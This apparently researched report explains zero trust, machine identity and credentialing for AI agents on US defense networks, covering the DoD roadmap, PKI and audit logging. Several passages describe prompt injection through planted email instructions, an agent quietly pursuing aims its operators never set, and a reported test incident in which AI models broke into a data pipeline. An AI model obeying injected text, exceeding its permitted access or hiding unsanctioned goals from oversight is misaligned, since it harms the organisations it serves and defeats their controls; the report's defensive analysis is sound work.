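# Zero trust and machine identity for AI agents in defense networks

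## Basic concepts of zero trust, machine identity and AI agents

Zero trust is a way of designing computer security in which no user, device or program is trusted just because of where it is on a network. A request for a file from a desk inside headquarters goes through the same checks as one from a hotel room. The United States Defense Department has ordered its components to adopt the design, with a first deadline at the end of fiscal 2027. It is also bringing in AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that choose their own steps and use tools, data and accounts to carry out a task. An agent has to log in, request data and act on systems, so it goes through the same checks as an officer or a web server. Engineers designed those checks with human intruders in mind, and it is much less settled how far they also limit an agent.

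"Department of War" is an authorized secondary title for the Defense Department under Executive Order 14347, according to a footnote in the National Security Agency's manual *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026).

### The perimeter model and why it failed

Older networks kept most of their defenses at the edge, with firewalls and monitored gateways between the internet and the internal network. A user who had logged in behind them could reach many systems. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in August 2020 as Special Publication 800-207, compares this to an airport. Passengers go through one security checkpoint, after which everyone in the terminal counts as trusted, and the checkpoint cannot control what they do at the gates.

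An attacker with a stolen password can pass through a perimeter gateway as the password's owner, then move from one machine to another inside the network. Security engineers call this lateral movement. For example, an intruder who starts on a clerk's laptop looks for other machines that respond, collects more passwords from them and tries those on servers until one opens a valuable account. NIST describes lateral movement as one of the biggest challenges federal agencies have faced. Perimeter gateways were poor at detecting attacks already inside the network, and they did not protect remote workers and cloud services outside it.

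The foreword of the Department of Defense's *DoD Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) begins, "Our adversaries are in our networks." According to another passage, which The Stack quotes in *Pentagon says hackers roam freely in its networks*, attackers often breach the perimeter and "roam freely within our information systems".

Better logins alone did not solve the problem. The Department of Defense issues its people a smart card, the Common Access Card, which is far harder to steal and use than a password. The card is good evidence of who someone is, but many system owners also treated it as permission and let in anyone with a valid card. A case study in the department's *DoD Enterprise Identity, Credential, and Access Management (ICAM) Reference Design* (2020) found that cardholders therefore had access to a broad range of resources that their jobs did not require.

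The idea of zero trust is older than the term. NIST traces it to "black core", a plan from the Defense Department and its network operator, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), to secure individual transactions instead of a network boundary. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicized a similar idea in 2004. John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust".

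### The NIST model

NIST describes access with four components. The *subject* is the user, application, device, or combination of them that requests access. The *resource* is what the subject requests, such as a database, a computing service, a printer or a motor on a network. A *policy decision point* and a *policy enforcement point* stand between them. The first decides whether to allow a request, and the second lets it through or blocks it.

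The decision point has two parts, a policy engine and a policy administrator. The policy engine makes and logs the decision. The policy administrator carries it out by signaling the enforcement point to open a connection and producing any credential the session needs. It can also signal the enforcement point to close the connection later if the engine withdraws its approval. These signals travel over a separate channel from the data the subject requested.

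In addition to a name and password, the engine can use the owner's access rules, the subject's identity record, the condition of the device (missing security updates, known flaws), reports of current attacks and logs of the subject's normal behavior. It can therefore refuse access after a correct login if the laptop has a known vulnerability.

Zero trust has seven tenets. All data sources and computing services count as resources, and all communication needs protection wherever it takes place. A subject gets access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task requires, and approval for one resource does not extend to another. Access rules take changing circumstances into account. The organization monitors the condition of its devices, checks identity and permission before allowing access and throughout the session, and uses what it learns to improve its rules.

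NIST calls these tenets an ideal that an organization may not reach in full. Access is granted per session, but an evaluation made "sometime recently" can be enough. Some implicit trust always remains, because an enforcement point cannot apply policy beyond the place where it sits. Designers can only shrink the trusted area, for example by putting a checkpoint in front of each database instead of one in front of the whole data center. A subject that has passed the last checkpoint is trusted without further checks.

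### Person and non-person entities

To apply zero trust, a network needs a record of who and what is on it. The Defense Department's term for the systems that keep and act on such records is identity, credential and access management (ICAM). The department's ICAM reference design sorts everything that can request access into two broad classes. A *person entity* is an individual, acting as themselves or in a role such as watch officer. A *non-person entity* (NPE) is a device, virtual machine, system, service or process that has an identifier and may hold credentials. "Machine identity" is the common term outside the department for an NPE's identity.

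Each entity has an identifier and attributes, which are recorded facts about it. A person who joins the department receives a permanent ten-digit number, and facts such as rank, clearance and completed training are linked to that number. For a non-person entity (NPE), the attributes may include a host name, a network address, the approval under which the system runs or the identity of the program that created it. An NPE cannot be held accountable for its actions, so the design requires a chain of accountability from every NPE to a sponsor, either a person or an organization.

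*Authentication* confirms an entity's claimed identity, usually with a credential. *Authorization* determines whether that entity may take a particular action on a particular resource. The smart-card systems handled authentication well but largely omitted authorization.

### One officer's request

An ordinary human request shows how the parts work together. For example, an Army logistics officer may need a unit's readiness record that is stored on SIPRNet, the department's main secret network. Long before she logs in, the department copies part of her identity record to SIPRNet from NIPRNet, its main unclassified network, and issues her a separate credential there. This credential is a digital certificate, a signed electronic document that ties her identifier to a cryptographic key. The owner of the readiness record has also already written a rule for it, which might require a secret clearance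 and membership of the planning staff for one region.

The Department of Defense design then gives roughly this sequence:

1. The officer presents her certificate to the system that holds the record.
2. The system confirms that an approved authority issued the certificate, reads the identifier in it, and checks that the certificate has not expired and that the authority has not revoked it. This completes authentication.
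3. She asks for the record. The system refers her identifier to a policy enforcement point, which turns to a policy decision point.
4. The decision point finds the owner's rule, fetches the officer's attributes from the databases that hold them and compares the two.
5. If they match, the decision point approves the request and the system releases the record. If an attribute is missing or does not meet the rule, she gets nothing.
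6. The systems involved write the event to their logs, and a log management system gathers the entries.

Many requests follow an older pattern, in which an administrator approves the officer's access in advance and the system looks her up in a list. The 2020 design allows both patterns. It also states that the central repository of entity records in its diagrams did not exist yet, so part of the sequence was still only planned.

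The stated aim of these controls is to give the right entity access to the right resource at the right time "for the right reason". The last part is hard because a rule can only compare recorded facts, and the officer's actual reason for wanting the record is not one of them. The rule checks her clearance and staff membership instead. Once she has the record on her screen, the department relies on her training, her judgment about what the record is for, and her knowledge that her name is in the log and her superiors can punish her.

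### How an AI agent differs from a script

Software has long used *service accounts*, which are logins that belong to programs instead of people. In a typical case, a script uses one to copy a set of files to a backup server every night. The script does what its author wrote, so an administrator can read it, list the files and servers it touches, and grant access only to those.

An AI agent receives a goal, often in plain language, and chooses its steps at run time. Asked to find out why a shipment is late, it may search a supply database, open an email thread, query a second database mentioned in the thread and draft a message to the depot. It might take different steps for another late shipment, because what it reads affects what it does next. Since nobody can list the steps beforehand, the owner has to grant access for everything the agent might need. Access control sets the agent's *reach*,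 meaning the resources it can touch and the actions it can take on each, and the model chooses its steps within that reach.

DISA makes the same distinction when it describes such agents as a shift from "passive automation" to systems that reason and act on behalf of human operators. The 2020 reference design, written before such agents were in common use, does not. It lists "artificial intelligence tools" among the processes that other systems start for a specific purpose, and robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed office tasks, among services. An AI agent fits the NPE category well enough, since it can have an identifier, a credential and a sponsor. But the attributes that the design gives as examples, which concern where a program runs, who approved it and what created it, do not distinguish a program that follows fixed instructions from one that makes its own plan.

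A short passage in NIST's 2020 publication anticipates part of the problem. It discusses AI and other software agents that manage network security, and calls the way they should authenticate themselves "an open issue". It warns that an agent may have to meet a weaker authentication standard than a human administrator, such as a fixed secret key where the human needs two forms of proof. An attacker might steal that key and impersonate the agent, or, without stealing the key, trick the agent into a task that the attacker has no permission to perform. If the agent is built on a language model, a sentence in a document can be enough to trick it. *Prompt injection* is text placed in material that an AI system reads, which the system then treats as an instruction.

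### The agents the department is bringing in

In an AI strategy memorandum of January 9, signed at the level of the secretary, the Department of War (2026) named seven "pace-setting projects", three of which bear directly on agents. GenAI.mil is to give the department's three million civilian and military personnel access to leading commercial AI models at all classification levels. Enterprise Agents is to build a "playbook" for developing and deploying agents quickly and securely in everyday workflows. Agent Network is to apply agents to battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

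The memorandum calls for first demonstrations within six months and for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. The model inside an agent may therefore change while the agent's account and permissions stay the same, and an access rule written around one model's behavior would then apply to another. The memorandum states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what its operators intend. It also orders wider data sharing across the department.

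DISA is interested more narrowly in agents that defend networks. In a statement printed in AFCEA International's *2026 TechNet Cyber Innovation Showcase* (2026), the program of a military technology conference held that June, the agency said it was exploring agents that could coordinate defensive work across many security tools. It asked how companies hold agents to least privilege within a zero trust design, and said that industry lacked mature standards for connecting agents securely and governing them. One risk it listed was that agents might "operate outside their intended scope".

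In an account in the same program, the contractor ECS Federal says its analysts each handled more than 2,500 security alerts a month before it added agents that investigate every alert as it arrives. By the company's own figure, 70% of first-level alerts now close without an analyst, but the summary gives no error rate. An agent that wrongly closes an alert lets an attack pass as normal activity. NIST names this failure and false alarms as the biggest risk of automated security tools.

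### The intruder and the admitted agent

Zero trust is meant to stop an outsider with a stolen credential. In a Department of Defense news story reprinted by DefenceTalk (2023), Randy Resnick, who led the department's zero trust office at the time, described an attacker who breaks in and then goes "laterally through the network, frequently under the noise floor of detection". With zero trust, he said, "that's not going to be possible". He added that the aim is to keep the adversary from even seeing the network or listing what is on it.

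This is a good plan against an intruder who has to explore. The stolen account probably lacks the access the intruder wants, so they must find out what else exists and try to reach it, and the decision point can refuse each request. These attempts also differ from the real owner's habits, so a system that tracks those habits can detect them. NIST is more careful than Resnick about the remaining risk. An attacker who takes over the account and computer of a human resources employee may still get into the employee database, because that employee is allowed to. Zero trust therefore makes some accounts much more valuable to steal than others. NIST groups malicious insiders with account thieves because both can misuse access that the account is allowed to have.

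An AI agent starts inside the network, where an attacker is trying to get. The department deliberately gave it a valid credential, a sponsor and the access its work requires. The risks it poses therefore differ in kind from those of an attacker who must find a way in.

An AI agent with permission to correct supply records may change the wrong ones by mistake, even though every request is authentic and authorized. An agent may also serve an outsider without any theft of credentials. An instruction planted in an email can lead it to use its own permissions for the outsider's purpose, while its credential, device and sponsor all pass verification. Finally, an agent may pursue an aim that its operators never gave it. This danger is the most speculative and the hardest for an access rule to address, because such an agent could choose steps that each fall within its permissions and so avoid the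 refusals that would reveal an intruder.

The older controls still offer some protection here. A policy decision point can refuse a request regardless of the motive behind it, so it should refuse an agent that requests a database outside its permissions as it would a thief, whether the agent made a mistake, was tricked or acted deliberately. But this protection depends on narrow permissions, and an agent is useful to the department largely because it can work across many systems at once.

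## The Defense Department's zero trust program and how much of it is in place

The Defense Department published its zero trust strategy in November 2022, ten months after it set up an office under its chief information officer to run the work. The strategy applies to NIPRNet, SIPRNet, industrial control systems and the computing built into military platforms. Its first planning window runs from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2027. The department presented it as a set of aims and left the technical design to its components (the military services, agencies and commands).

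The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), rather than the department, sets the zero trust guidance for national security systems, a legal category that includes classified networks.

### Pillars, capabilities and activities

The program has seven pillars, or broad areas of work, such as users, devices and data. The pillars contain 45 capabilities, which break down into 152 activities that an organization can plan, pay for and finish. Components must complete 91 of these activities, the *target level*, by the end of fiscal 2027 (September 30, 2027). The other 61, the *advanced level*, are due by the end of fiscal 2032. The counts below come from the Department of Defense's roadmap, which lists the capabilities and activities.

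| Pillar | Capabilities | Target-level activities | Advanced activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Device | 7 | 14 | 10 |
| Application and workload | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| Data | 7 | 17 | 14 |
| Network and environment | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Automation and orchestration | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| Visibility and analytics | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 45 | 91 | 61 |

The Continuous Authentication capability shows how the two levels differ. At the target level, a component must authenticate users and non-person entities (NPEs) at least once per session and again during the session, usually after a set time. The advanced level adds checks triggered by what the user does, such as changing privileges or making a particular transaction. Under the 2027 target-level rules, an officer who logs in at nine and tries to change her own permissions at ten might not be checked again if the timer has not run out.

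The advanced step fits software badly. The roadmap's example of an extra check is a multi-factor prompt pushed to the user, but a program has no phone on which to approve it. The capability for multi-factor authentication has the same problem. It requires "users and non-user entities" to present two of three kinds of proof: something they know, something they hold, or a physical trait such as a fingerprint. A program can store a password and hold a key, but it has no physical traits, and an attacker who takes over the machine where it runs may get both the password and the key.

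The roadmap nearly always treats AI as a tool for running the defenses. Under one advanced activity, components move decisions about automated security workflows to AI "as much as possible" to free staff for other work. Under another, they train algorithms on earlier access rules so that AI can decide who gets access to data and services. No activity covers AI agents requesting access. The department drew up the first official list of activities in January 2023. The current revision updates only the target level, mainly to state who is responsible for each activity and what counts as finishing it.

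### Orders and guidance since 2022

Components control much of their own spending, so a strategy alone has limited influence over them. In 2025 the department followed its strategy with Directive-Type Memorandum 25-003, a type of order it uses when a matter cannot wait for a full directive. In *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack*, an article for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, Capra, Forbes and colleagues (2026) credit a Pentagon memorandum from that year with institutionalizing governance of the program and setting expectations across the department. The memorandum added authority, while the technical content stayed in the roadmap.

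In 2026 the NSA published its *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines*, a series of manuals for the engineers who put zero trust in place. The series opens with a primer and a Discovery Phase, in which an organization identifies its data, applications and services and who is using them, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Unveils Zero Trust Implementation Guidance*. The next two manuals cover Phase One, whose 36 activities establish a secure baseline, and Phase Two, whose 41 activities connect the main zero trust tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Publishes New Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines*. That leaves 14 of the 91 target-level activities for discovery.

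The manuals cover only the target level. The NSA has said it may later write Phases Three and Four, for the advanced level. It counts 42 of the 45 capabilities at the target level because the other three have no activity due before the advanced level: continuous monitoring of an application's authorization to operate, artificial intelligence, and access policies that update themselves as conditions change.

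Brian Soby, co-founder of the security company AppOmni, praised the manuals' attention to what happens after login. He told Infosecurity Magazine that many successful attacks now come after authentication, where identity and device checks offer little protection unless defenders can also see inside the application. He criticized organizations that buy network access controls and consider the job done. Each application also decides what a logged-in user may do, and those decisions may not be visible at a network gateway. Soby has a commercial interest in this argument, but it matters for agents because they do all of their work after logging in.

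The department promised to replace the 2022 strategy with a version 2.0 in about March 2026. MeriTalk's *Military Cyber Leaders Accelerate Zero Trust, Modernization Efforts* reported in February 2026 that an update would come that year, with added guidance for weapons and critical infrastructure. Later coverage shows little sign of it. On November 23, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) still described a self-imposed deadline at the end of fiscal 2027 and mentioned no new strategy.

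### Where the roadmap covers non-person entities

Eleven of the 152 activities name NPEs. Eight are in the target level and three come later. The abbreviations PKI and IdP recur in their titles. Public key infrastructure (PKI) is the system that issues and checks digital certificates, and an identity provider (IdP) is a service that confirms identities for other systems.

| Activity | Level | What it requires for NPEs |
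|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1 Inventory User | Target | An authoritative source of identity records |
| 1.2.1 Implement App Based Permissions per Enterprise | Target | Same description as 1.1.1, but the outcomes concern users and personnel |
| 1.8.1 Single Authentication | Target | Authentication at least once per session |
| 1.9.1 Enterprise PKI/IDP Pt1 | Target | Naming standards and a verified digital identity that the department can track |
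| 2.1.2 NPE/PKI, Device under Management | Target | Certificates for servers, routers, applications and others that support them |
| 2.1.3 Enterprise IDP Pt1 | Target | Static attributes in the identity provider, an approved exception, or retirement |
| 2.6.2 Enterprise Device Management Pt1 | Target | Tracking in the device management system, where applicable |
| 5.4.2 Application & Device Micro segmentation | Target | Access control by role, attribute and condition |
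| 2.1.4 Enterprise IDP Pt2 | Advanced | More attributes, such as location and usage patterns |
| 2.3.6 Enterprise PKI Pt1 | Advanced | Certificates for all NPEs, with retirement or minimal access for those that cannot use them |
| 3.4.5 Enrich Attributes for Resource Authorization Pt1 | Advanced | A basic risk rating that feeds into access decisions |

By the 2027 deadline, a program on the network should have a name, a certificate if it can use one, a record in the identity provider and at least one login check per session. This improves on a shared password in a configuration file. If an agent damages a database, investigators should be able to tell which agent it was.

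The required record covers little, though. A *static* attribute is a fact that stays the same, such as the sponsor's name or the server where the program runs. With an agent, the facts most relevant to risk can change within a single task. The agent may have just read an email from outside the department, or its owner may have replaced its model the week before. Usage patterns enter the record only at the advanced level, and the risk rating comes later still. The rating depends on six earlier activities, five of which are also advanced. A component could meet every deadline and have no risk rating for its agents until fiscal 2032.

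Some target-level activities cover software without using the term NPE. Under "Deny User by Default", components audit permissions and revoke the excess, including those held by application and service identities. This may be the most useful activity for limiting an agent's reach, because it applies to access the agent has already accumulated. The target level also requires just-in-time access, which grants a privilege when a task needs it and removes it afterwards. That is less helpful for limiting agents because its stated outcome covers "administrative users", and an agent that corrects supply records is probably not an administrator.

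Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who directs DISA, sees no need for separate defenses against rogue AI. He was responding to a question about an incident in which OpenAI's models, during internal testing, reportedly broke into a data pipeline at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanton called the incident "eye-opening" and said it did not matter whether the breach was intentional, because the same defenses keep an AI-enabled system out of the environment either way.

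He has a good case when the AI system attacks from outside. But the department's own agents already have access, so the useful controls for them are those that narrow permissions and respond to behavior during a session. Much of that work comes only at the roadmap's advanced level.

### Weapons and operational technology

*Operational technology* (OT) is computing that runs physical equipment, such as a power plant, a fuel pump or a building's elevators. It is on a later schedule than office and data systems. Slides by Resnick (2025) give these dates:

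| Systems, unclassified and secret | Target level | Advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2032 |
| Operational technology | Fiscal 2030 (notional) | Fiscal 2033 (notional) |

"Notional" means that the department is planning around these dates but has not yet made them binding. In November 2025 it issued a separate list of zero trust activities for OT, with 84 minimum activities and 21 advanced ones (Federal News Network, *Five stages to secure military operational technology using zero trust*, 2026). The civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and several other departments followed in April 2026 with a joint guide for organizations with OT systems (CISA, 2026).

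The list is separate because industrial controllers work differently from ordinary computers. Aaron Bishop, the Department of the Air Force's chief information security officer, told Breaking Defense (2025) that a programmable logic controller, the small computer that switches industrial equipment on and off, does not connect or operate like a laptop. He called the activities written for ordinary computers "arbitrary" when applied to this equipment. An old controller may have no way to store a certificate or answer an identity check, and taking it offline for an upgrade can mean shutting down whatever it controls.

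Weapons systems are further behind, and Resnick's schedule doesn't give even notional dates for them. In February 2026 the department was still planning its guidance for them, and in December *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) described officials working to secure legacy hardware. The Agent Network project is meant to bring agents into battle management, up to the execution of strikes. If the project keeps to its pace, agents could be sending requests to weapons systems well before those systems can check the requests as zero trust requires. Something between the agent and the weapon, such as a gateway, would then have to check them.

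### Claims of progress and tests

Most public accounts of progress on ordinary networks come from the organizations doing the work. Gary Buchanan, chief information security officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in February 2026 that his agency was in the second year of implementation and on schedule. According to MeriTalk, the agency first paid for shared identity, access and auditing services, then offered them to its individual programs. It also built an assessment tool to find the gaps in programs that could not fully use those services. The U.S. Army's *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits an Army AI tool with significantly speeding up the transition. These self-reported claims are not evidence that the networks would now stop an attacker.

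By 2024, Flank Speed, the Navy's cloud service for email and office work, had completed 151 of the 152 zero trust activities, eight years before the department requires the full list. This is strong evidence that a modern, centrally managed cloud service can complete the activities. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the department can, since a component may run hundreds of applications of different ages, some of which cannot use the standard login.

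DISA's own package of zero trust tools, Thunderdome, controls how users and devices connect to networks and applications. It is installed at more than 500 sites, but people still have to write the rules and keep them current. In November, Stanton asked an audience whether anyone there had actually operated a zero trust environment, and said that configuring the firewalls, enforcement points and network segments was "non-trivial". Harper also quotes him as saying that it is "a dream" to hand such a system to a combatant command without training and expect the right data to reach the right place. DISA is building the training in parallel.

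Stanton also worried about automation. To keep up with attackers who use AI, the program will have to rely on software, including the agents it is meant to limit, to change network configurations by itself. But a change in one place can have unforeseen effects two or three steps away, and he doubts that the department can automate safely until its architecture is simpler and more standard.

A component can also complete an activity without covering every system. Many target-level activities let a component approve exceptions for systems that cannot comply, provided it has analyzed the risk. Under activity 2.1.3, for example, a service account that cannot join the identity provider can stay in use with an approved exception, and the activity still counts as complete. Exceptions are reasonable for a fuel depot that cannot replace its software this year, but because of them, two components with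 the same score can have very different numbers of programs outside the controls.

The department checks claims like these with purple-team assessments, in which a red team attacks a system as an adversary would, a blue team defends it, and the two share what they find as they go. This is much better evidence than a checklist, because attackers will get past a rule that exists on paper but does not work. Still, the result depends on what the attackers try. A team that starts with a stolen password tests the threat the strategy was written to address. To learn how far an AI agent already admitted to the network could go, the team would have to start with the agent's own valid account, plant a misleading instruction in something the agent reads, and count what the agent reached or changed.

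Even good scores soon go out of date. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, December 2026) discusses a reported breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud platform, in light of the coming deadline and cites experts who call zero trust a moving target.

### Faults in the shared identity system

In 2025 the department's chief information officer made DISA responsible for an identity, credential and access management (ICAM) system that the whole department could use, up to the secret level, by September 2027. On November 6, 2026, DISA asked companies to propose a prototype of a replacement for the existing system. That request is the most candid official account of what does not work, and *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the faults that the agency listed.

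The first is a fragmented set of directories, the databases that hold identity records. When an entity has records in several directories, a correction in one may not reach the others, so a decision point could approve a request based on outdated information.

DISA also described "severe latency" in FedHub, the service that lets people use systems outside their own military branch. A person might put up with a slow check a few times a day, but an agent that collects data from three services could make hundreds of requests in one task and wait at each one. These delays give the agent's owner a reason to ask for broad access in advance or copy the data somewhere closer, either of which would expand what the agent can reach.

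The most serious fault for zero trust is in authorization. The existing system relies on older models that prevent it from properly evaluating a requester's current identity attributes at the moment of the request. Target-level activities call for this dynamic evaluation, and activity 5.4.2 extends it to NPEs. A component can build it for its own applications, but it still needs reliable attributes for people and NPEs from elsewhere in the department.

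The last fault concerns separation of roles, the rule that whoever requests a payment should not be able to approve it. DISA said that some workflows undermine this separation, violate the department's mandates on financial controls, threaten supply chain integrity and create material weaknesses in audits. The rule depends on a different decision-maker holding each role. A single agent with accounts on both sides of a transaction could request and approve it within the same second, and each account would look legitimate.

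DISA's admissions deserve more weight than a statement that work is on schedule, particularly because DISA calls this system the "critical first layer" of the department's zero trust design and the gateway for every later security decision. An agency that wants money for a replacement has a motive to describe the old system harshly. But DISA was describing its own system in a procurement document, for bidders who will have to fix it, and exaggeration there would cause it problems later.

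Bids were due by November 30, 2026, which leaves only ten months until the system is supposed to be ready. In that time DISA has to choose a company, test the prototype on unclassified and secret networks, and move existing users across without unscheduled downtime in dependent mission systems. DISA listed the features it wants in a controlled annex, so the public cannot tell whether it has asked for anything specific to AI agents.

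## How an AI agent gets an identity and what that identity proves

Neither DISA's current identity system nor its replacement can check an AI agent that has no record and no credential. The Defense Department (DoD) has long issued both to servers, routers and other machines, and its policy now covers AI. Instruction 8520.02, on public key infrastructure (PKI), lists "artificial intelligence bots" among non-person entities (NPEs) and allows certificates for AI that acts on behalf of individuals or organizations (DoD, 2023). Instruction 8520.04, on access management, requires every NPE that acts as a user to have its own identity, credential and account (DoD, 2024).

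### Registration, keys and certificates

Suppose a logistics command wants an agent to correct supply records on NIPRNet. The agent first needs a sponsor to answer for its actions. In the Department of Defense's 2020 reference design, the sponsor requests an identifier from a database of identity records, configures the agent, and adds the agent's attributes, including the sponsor's identity, to the record. The sponsor can itself be a non-person entity (NPE), so a program that launches agents can register them without a person taking part. The chain of accountability must still end with a person or organization.

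The agent also needs a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers. Its software keeps one, the private key, secret and signs data with it. Anyone can check the signature with the other, the public key, but it isn't feasible to work out the private key from the public one.

To get a certificate, the software sends a request to a certificate authority, the service that signs certificates. A registration authority must approve the request first, according to DoD Cyber Exchange, the department's public website for security guidance. Machines also have a faster route, described in the fiscal 2020 report from DOT&E, the department's operational testing office. Through this system, registered sponsors can obtain certificates for devices and software, singly or in bulk, without a registration authority's approval. This would suit a command with hundreds of agents, but it leaves the sponsor as the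 main check on what receives a certificate.

DISA runs one PKI for unclassified networks and another for secret networks, so an agent that works on both would need two certificates. Some components also run their own certificate authorities for machines, but those certificates are for use on the component's local network. An agent that serves several military branches therefore needs a certificate from the department.

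To log in, the agent presents its certificate. The receiving system sends data specific to that connection, the agent's software signs the data with the private key, and the system checks the signature against the public key in the certificate. A thief who copies only the certificate cannot complete this step, which is called proof of possession.

Anyone who copies a private key can impersonate its owner, so where the key is stored matters. An officer's key is stored on the chip in her smart card. Machines can also keep keys in protected hardware, but DoD's PKI instruction describes software certificates as intended mainly for non-person entities (NPEs), and the 2020 design warns that private keys stored in software can be copied.

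### Renewal and revocation

Department certificates typically last three years or less, according to STIG Viewer (2021), a website that republishes the department's security guides. Before a certificate expires, an NPE can use it to authenticate itself and obtain the next one, or the sponsor can vouch for the NPE again. This works well for a router, which remains the same device throughout. But if an owner replaces the model inside an agent, the agent could still renew its certificate without anyone having to examine the new model. The department wants models updated so often that one certificate could outlast many of them.

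The sponsor or another authorized party can ask the issuer to revoke a certificate before it expires. The issuer confirms that the requester is authorized, revokes the certificate and notifies the identity databases. Other systems learn of the revocation by checking a published list of revoked certificates or an online status service. A system that checks neither will keep accepting the certificate until it expires.

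The department keeps a person's identity record after they leave and marks it inactive. The 2020 design does not require this for NPEs, although a component can archive the record of a retired one. Archiving should be compulsory for agents, because an investigator may discover the damaged supply records months after the agent has gone and will need to know who sponsored it and what it could access.

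### Short-lived credentials and SPIFFE

Some agents run for only a few minutes, and the 2020 design includes a procedure for short-lived programs. In its example, a cloud application starts 10,000 instances of a program to process data after a real-world event and shuts them all down three days later. Each instance gets five key pairs, so the application needs 50,000 certificates. It generates the keys, obtains the certificates automatically, distributes both and later asks for the certificates to be revoked.

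The department could not do this in 2020. According to the design, the department had no automated interface to the issuing authority and no process for vetting short-lived entities, issuing and checking their credentials, or giving them permissions. On SIPRNet, staff still issued machine credentials by hand, and no department-wide system registered or named the machines.

Commercial cloud operators handle short-lived programs with *workload identity*, a short-lived, cryptographically checkable credential for a running program. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 standards, laws, papers and industry reports, explain it through SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). With SPIRE, the software that puts SPIFFE into practice, the sequence is roughly as follows:

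1. A newly started program asks for an identity.
2. SPIRE checks properties of the program and its surroundings, such as the machine it runs on. This check is called attestation.
3. If the properties match a rule that the operator has written, SPIRE issues a credential that expires soon afterwards.
4. The program presents this credential to other services and gets a fresh one before it expires.

The operator does not have to enroll each copy of a program or store a password where the copies can read it. A stolen credential soon stops working. Some protection depends on whether the credential is a certificate with a private key or a signed token. Anyone who copies a token can usually use it until it expires, because a token requires no proof of possession.

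Otsuka and colleagues compare ten entries and consider only SPIFFE, which they group with a related standards effort called WIMSE, ready for production use. They point out that it covers only identity, authenticating "the container and not the content", and does not decide what a program may do.

### What a valid credential leaves open

An agent's successful login proves that a running program holds a particular private key and that an authority tied that key to a particular name. With SPIFFE, it also proves that the program had the expected properties when it received the credential. Much of what an investigator would want to know about the agent remains unproven. Otsuka and colleagues separate four kinds of non-human identity, which makes these gaps easier to see.

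| Kind of identity | What it refers to | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) | A model card or a hash of the weights |
| Agent | One configuration of the model, with its instructions and tools | An agent card or a hash of the instructions |
| Workload | One running process | A SPIFFE credential |
| Delegated | Authority that comes from a person or organization | A token that records the grant |

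The supply agent's certificate does not establish which model or version is running. Developers often publish a model card, a document about a model's training, intended use and test results, but nothing ties the card cryptographically to the model in use. An issuer could record a *hash* of the model's weights, a short value computed from the weights file that changes if anyone alters the file. It could then refuse to renew the certificate if the hash had changed. But if a commercial provider runs the model on its own servers, the department would have to trust the provider to report the hash honestly.

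The certificate does not prove what the agent's instructions are either, because the agent's owner can rewrite them without changing the certificate. A hash of the instructions would reveal that edit, but it would not reveal a prompt injection, which is in an email or document that the agent reads later and leaves the original instructions intact.

It can also be unclear which copy of an agent made a request. For short-lived processes, the 2020 design calls for a unique identifier for each instance and a record of the system that created it. SPIFFE can give every copy its own credential, but an operator may still give them all the same name. The department has strict rules for the equivalent problem with people. Several watch officers may take turns with one smart card, but they must sign it in and out, and two people may never use it at once. This works because the card is a single physical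 object, whereas a software key can be copied and used by fifty copies of an agent at the same moment.

The certificate also names the agent but not the person it is working for. The 2020 design allows a separate signed statement to include both names, but that is delegation, which needs its own controls.

### What the log shows after an incident

Suppose the supply agent moves 400 records to the wrong depot at 2:10 one morning. DoD's access instruction requires logs of requests for identified resources to include the user's identity, the resource, the date and time, and whether the system granted access. How the agent logged in determines what investigators can learn from those entries.

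| How the agent logs in | Identity in the log | What investigators still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| With a captain's login | The captain | Whether she or the agent made each change |
| With a shared service account | The account | Which of the programs that use the account made the changes |
| With its own identity | The agent, whose record names its sponsor | Which model, instructions and copy were running, and who asked for the work |

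Letting the agent use the captain's login is the worst arrangement. The log would attribute the agent's actions to her, and she might have to prove that she didn't take them. If administrators disabled the login to stop the agent, they would also lock her out. The access instruction forbids this, since an NPE may not have an identifier that also belongs to a person. It also restricts the numbers that NPE accounts may contain, so that nobody mistakes one for a person's ID number.

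With a shared service account, investigators at least know that software made the changes. But if three agents and a nightly script all use the account, investigators need other evidence to tell which one made a change, such as which machine each request came from. The instruction's requirement for unique accounts should rule out this kind of sharing too.

Companies often use the weaker arrangements. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. Others let agents inherit human credentials. These figures come from industry, so they do not measure how often defense components break the department's rules.

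An agent's own identity is the best of the three, because investigators can go directly to the right sponsor and administrators can disable one agent without affecting anyone else. The department would have to record more about each agent to fill the remaining gaps, and the access instruction offers a way to do so. When a system decides a request by comparing current attributes with a rule, it must log the attributes it used. If the rule for supply records required an approved model version, each log entry would include the version.

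Agents may be the least likely users to benefit. Where a non-person entity's attributes are unavailable, the instruction tells system owners to assign its permissions in advance, even if people on the same system go through attribute checks. A component that records few facts about its agents will therefore also have less informative logs when one causes damage.

### The workflow guide and an agent that lasts a day

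In August 2026, the DoW chief information officer issued the *DoW ICAM Workflow Implementation Guide*, which sets out how components should replace a paper-based access request form with automated workflows by the end of September 2027. The guide classes "non-human identities or persistent integrations" as high-risk access, along with administrator roles and bulk data export.

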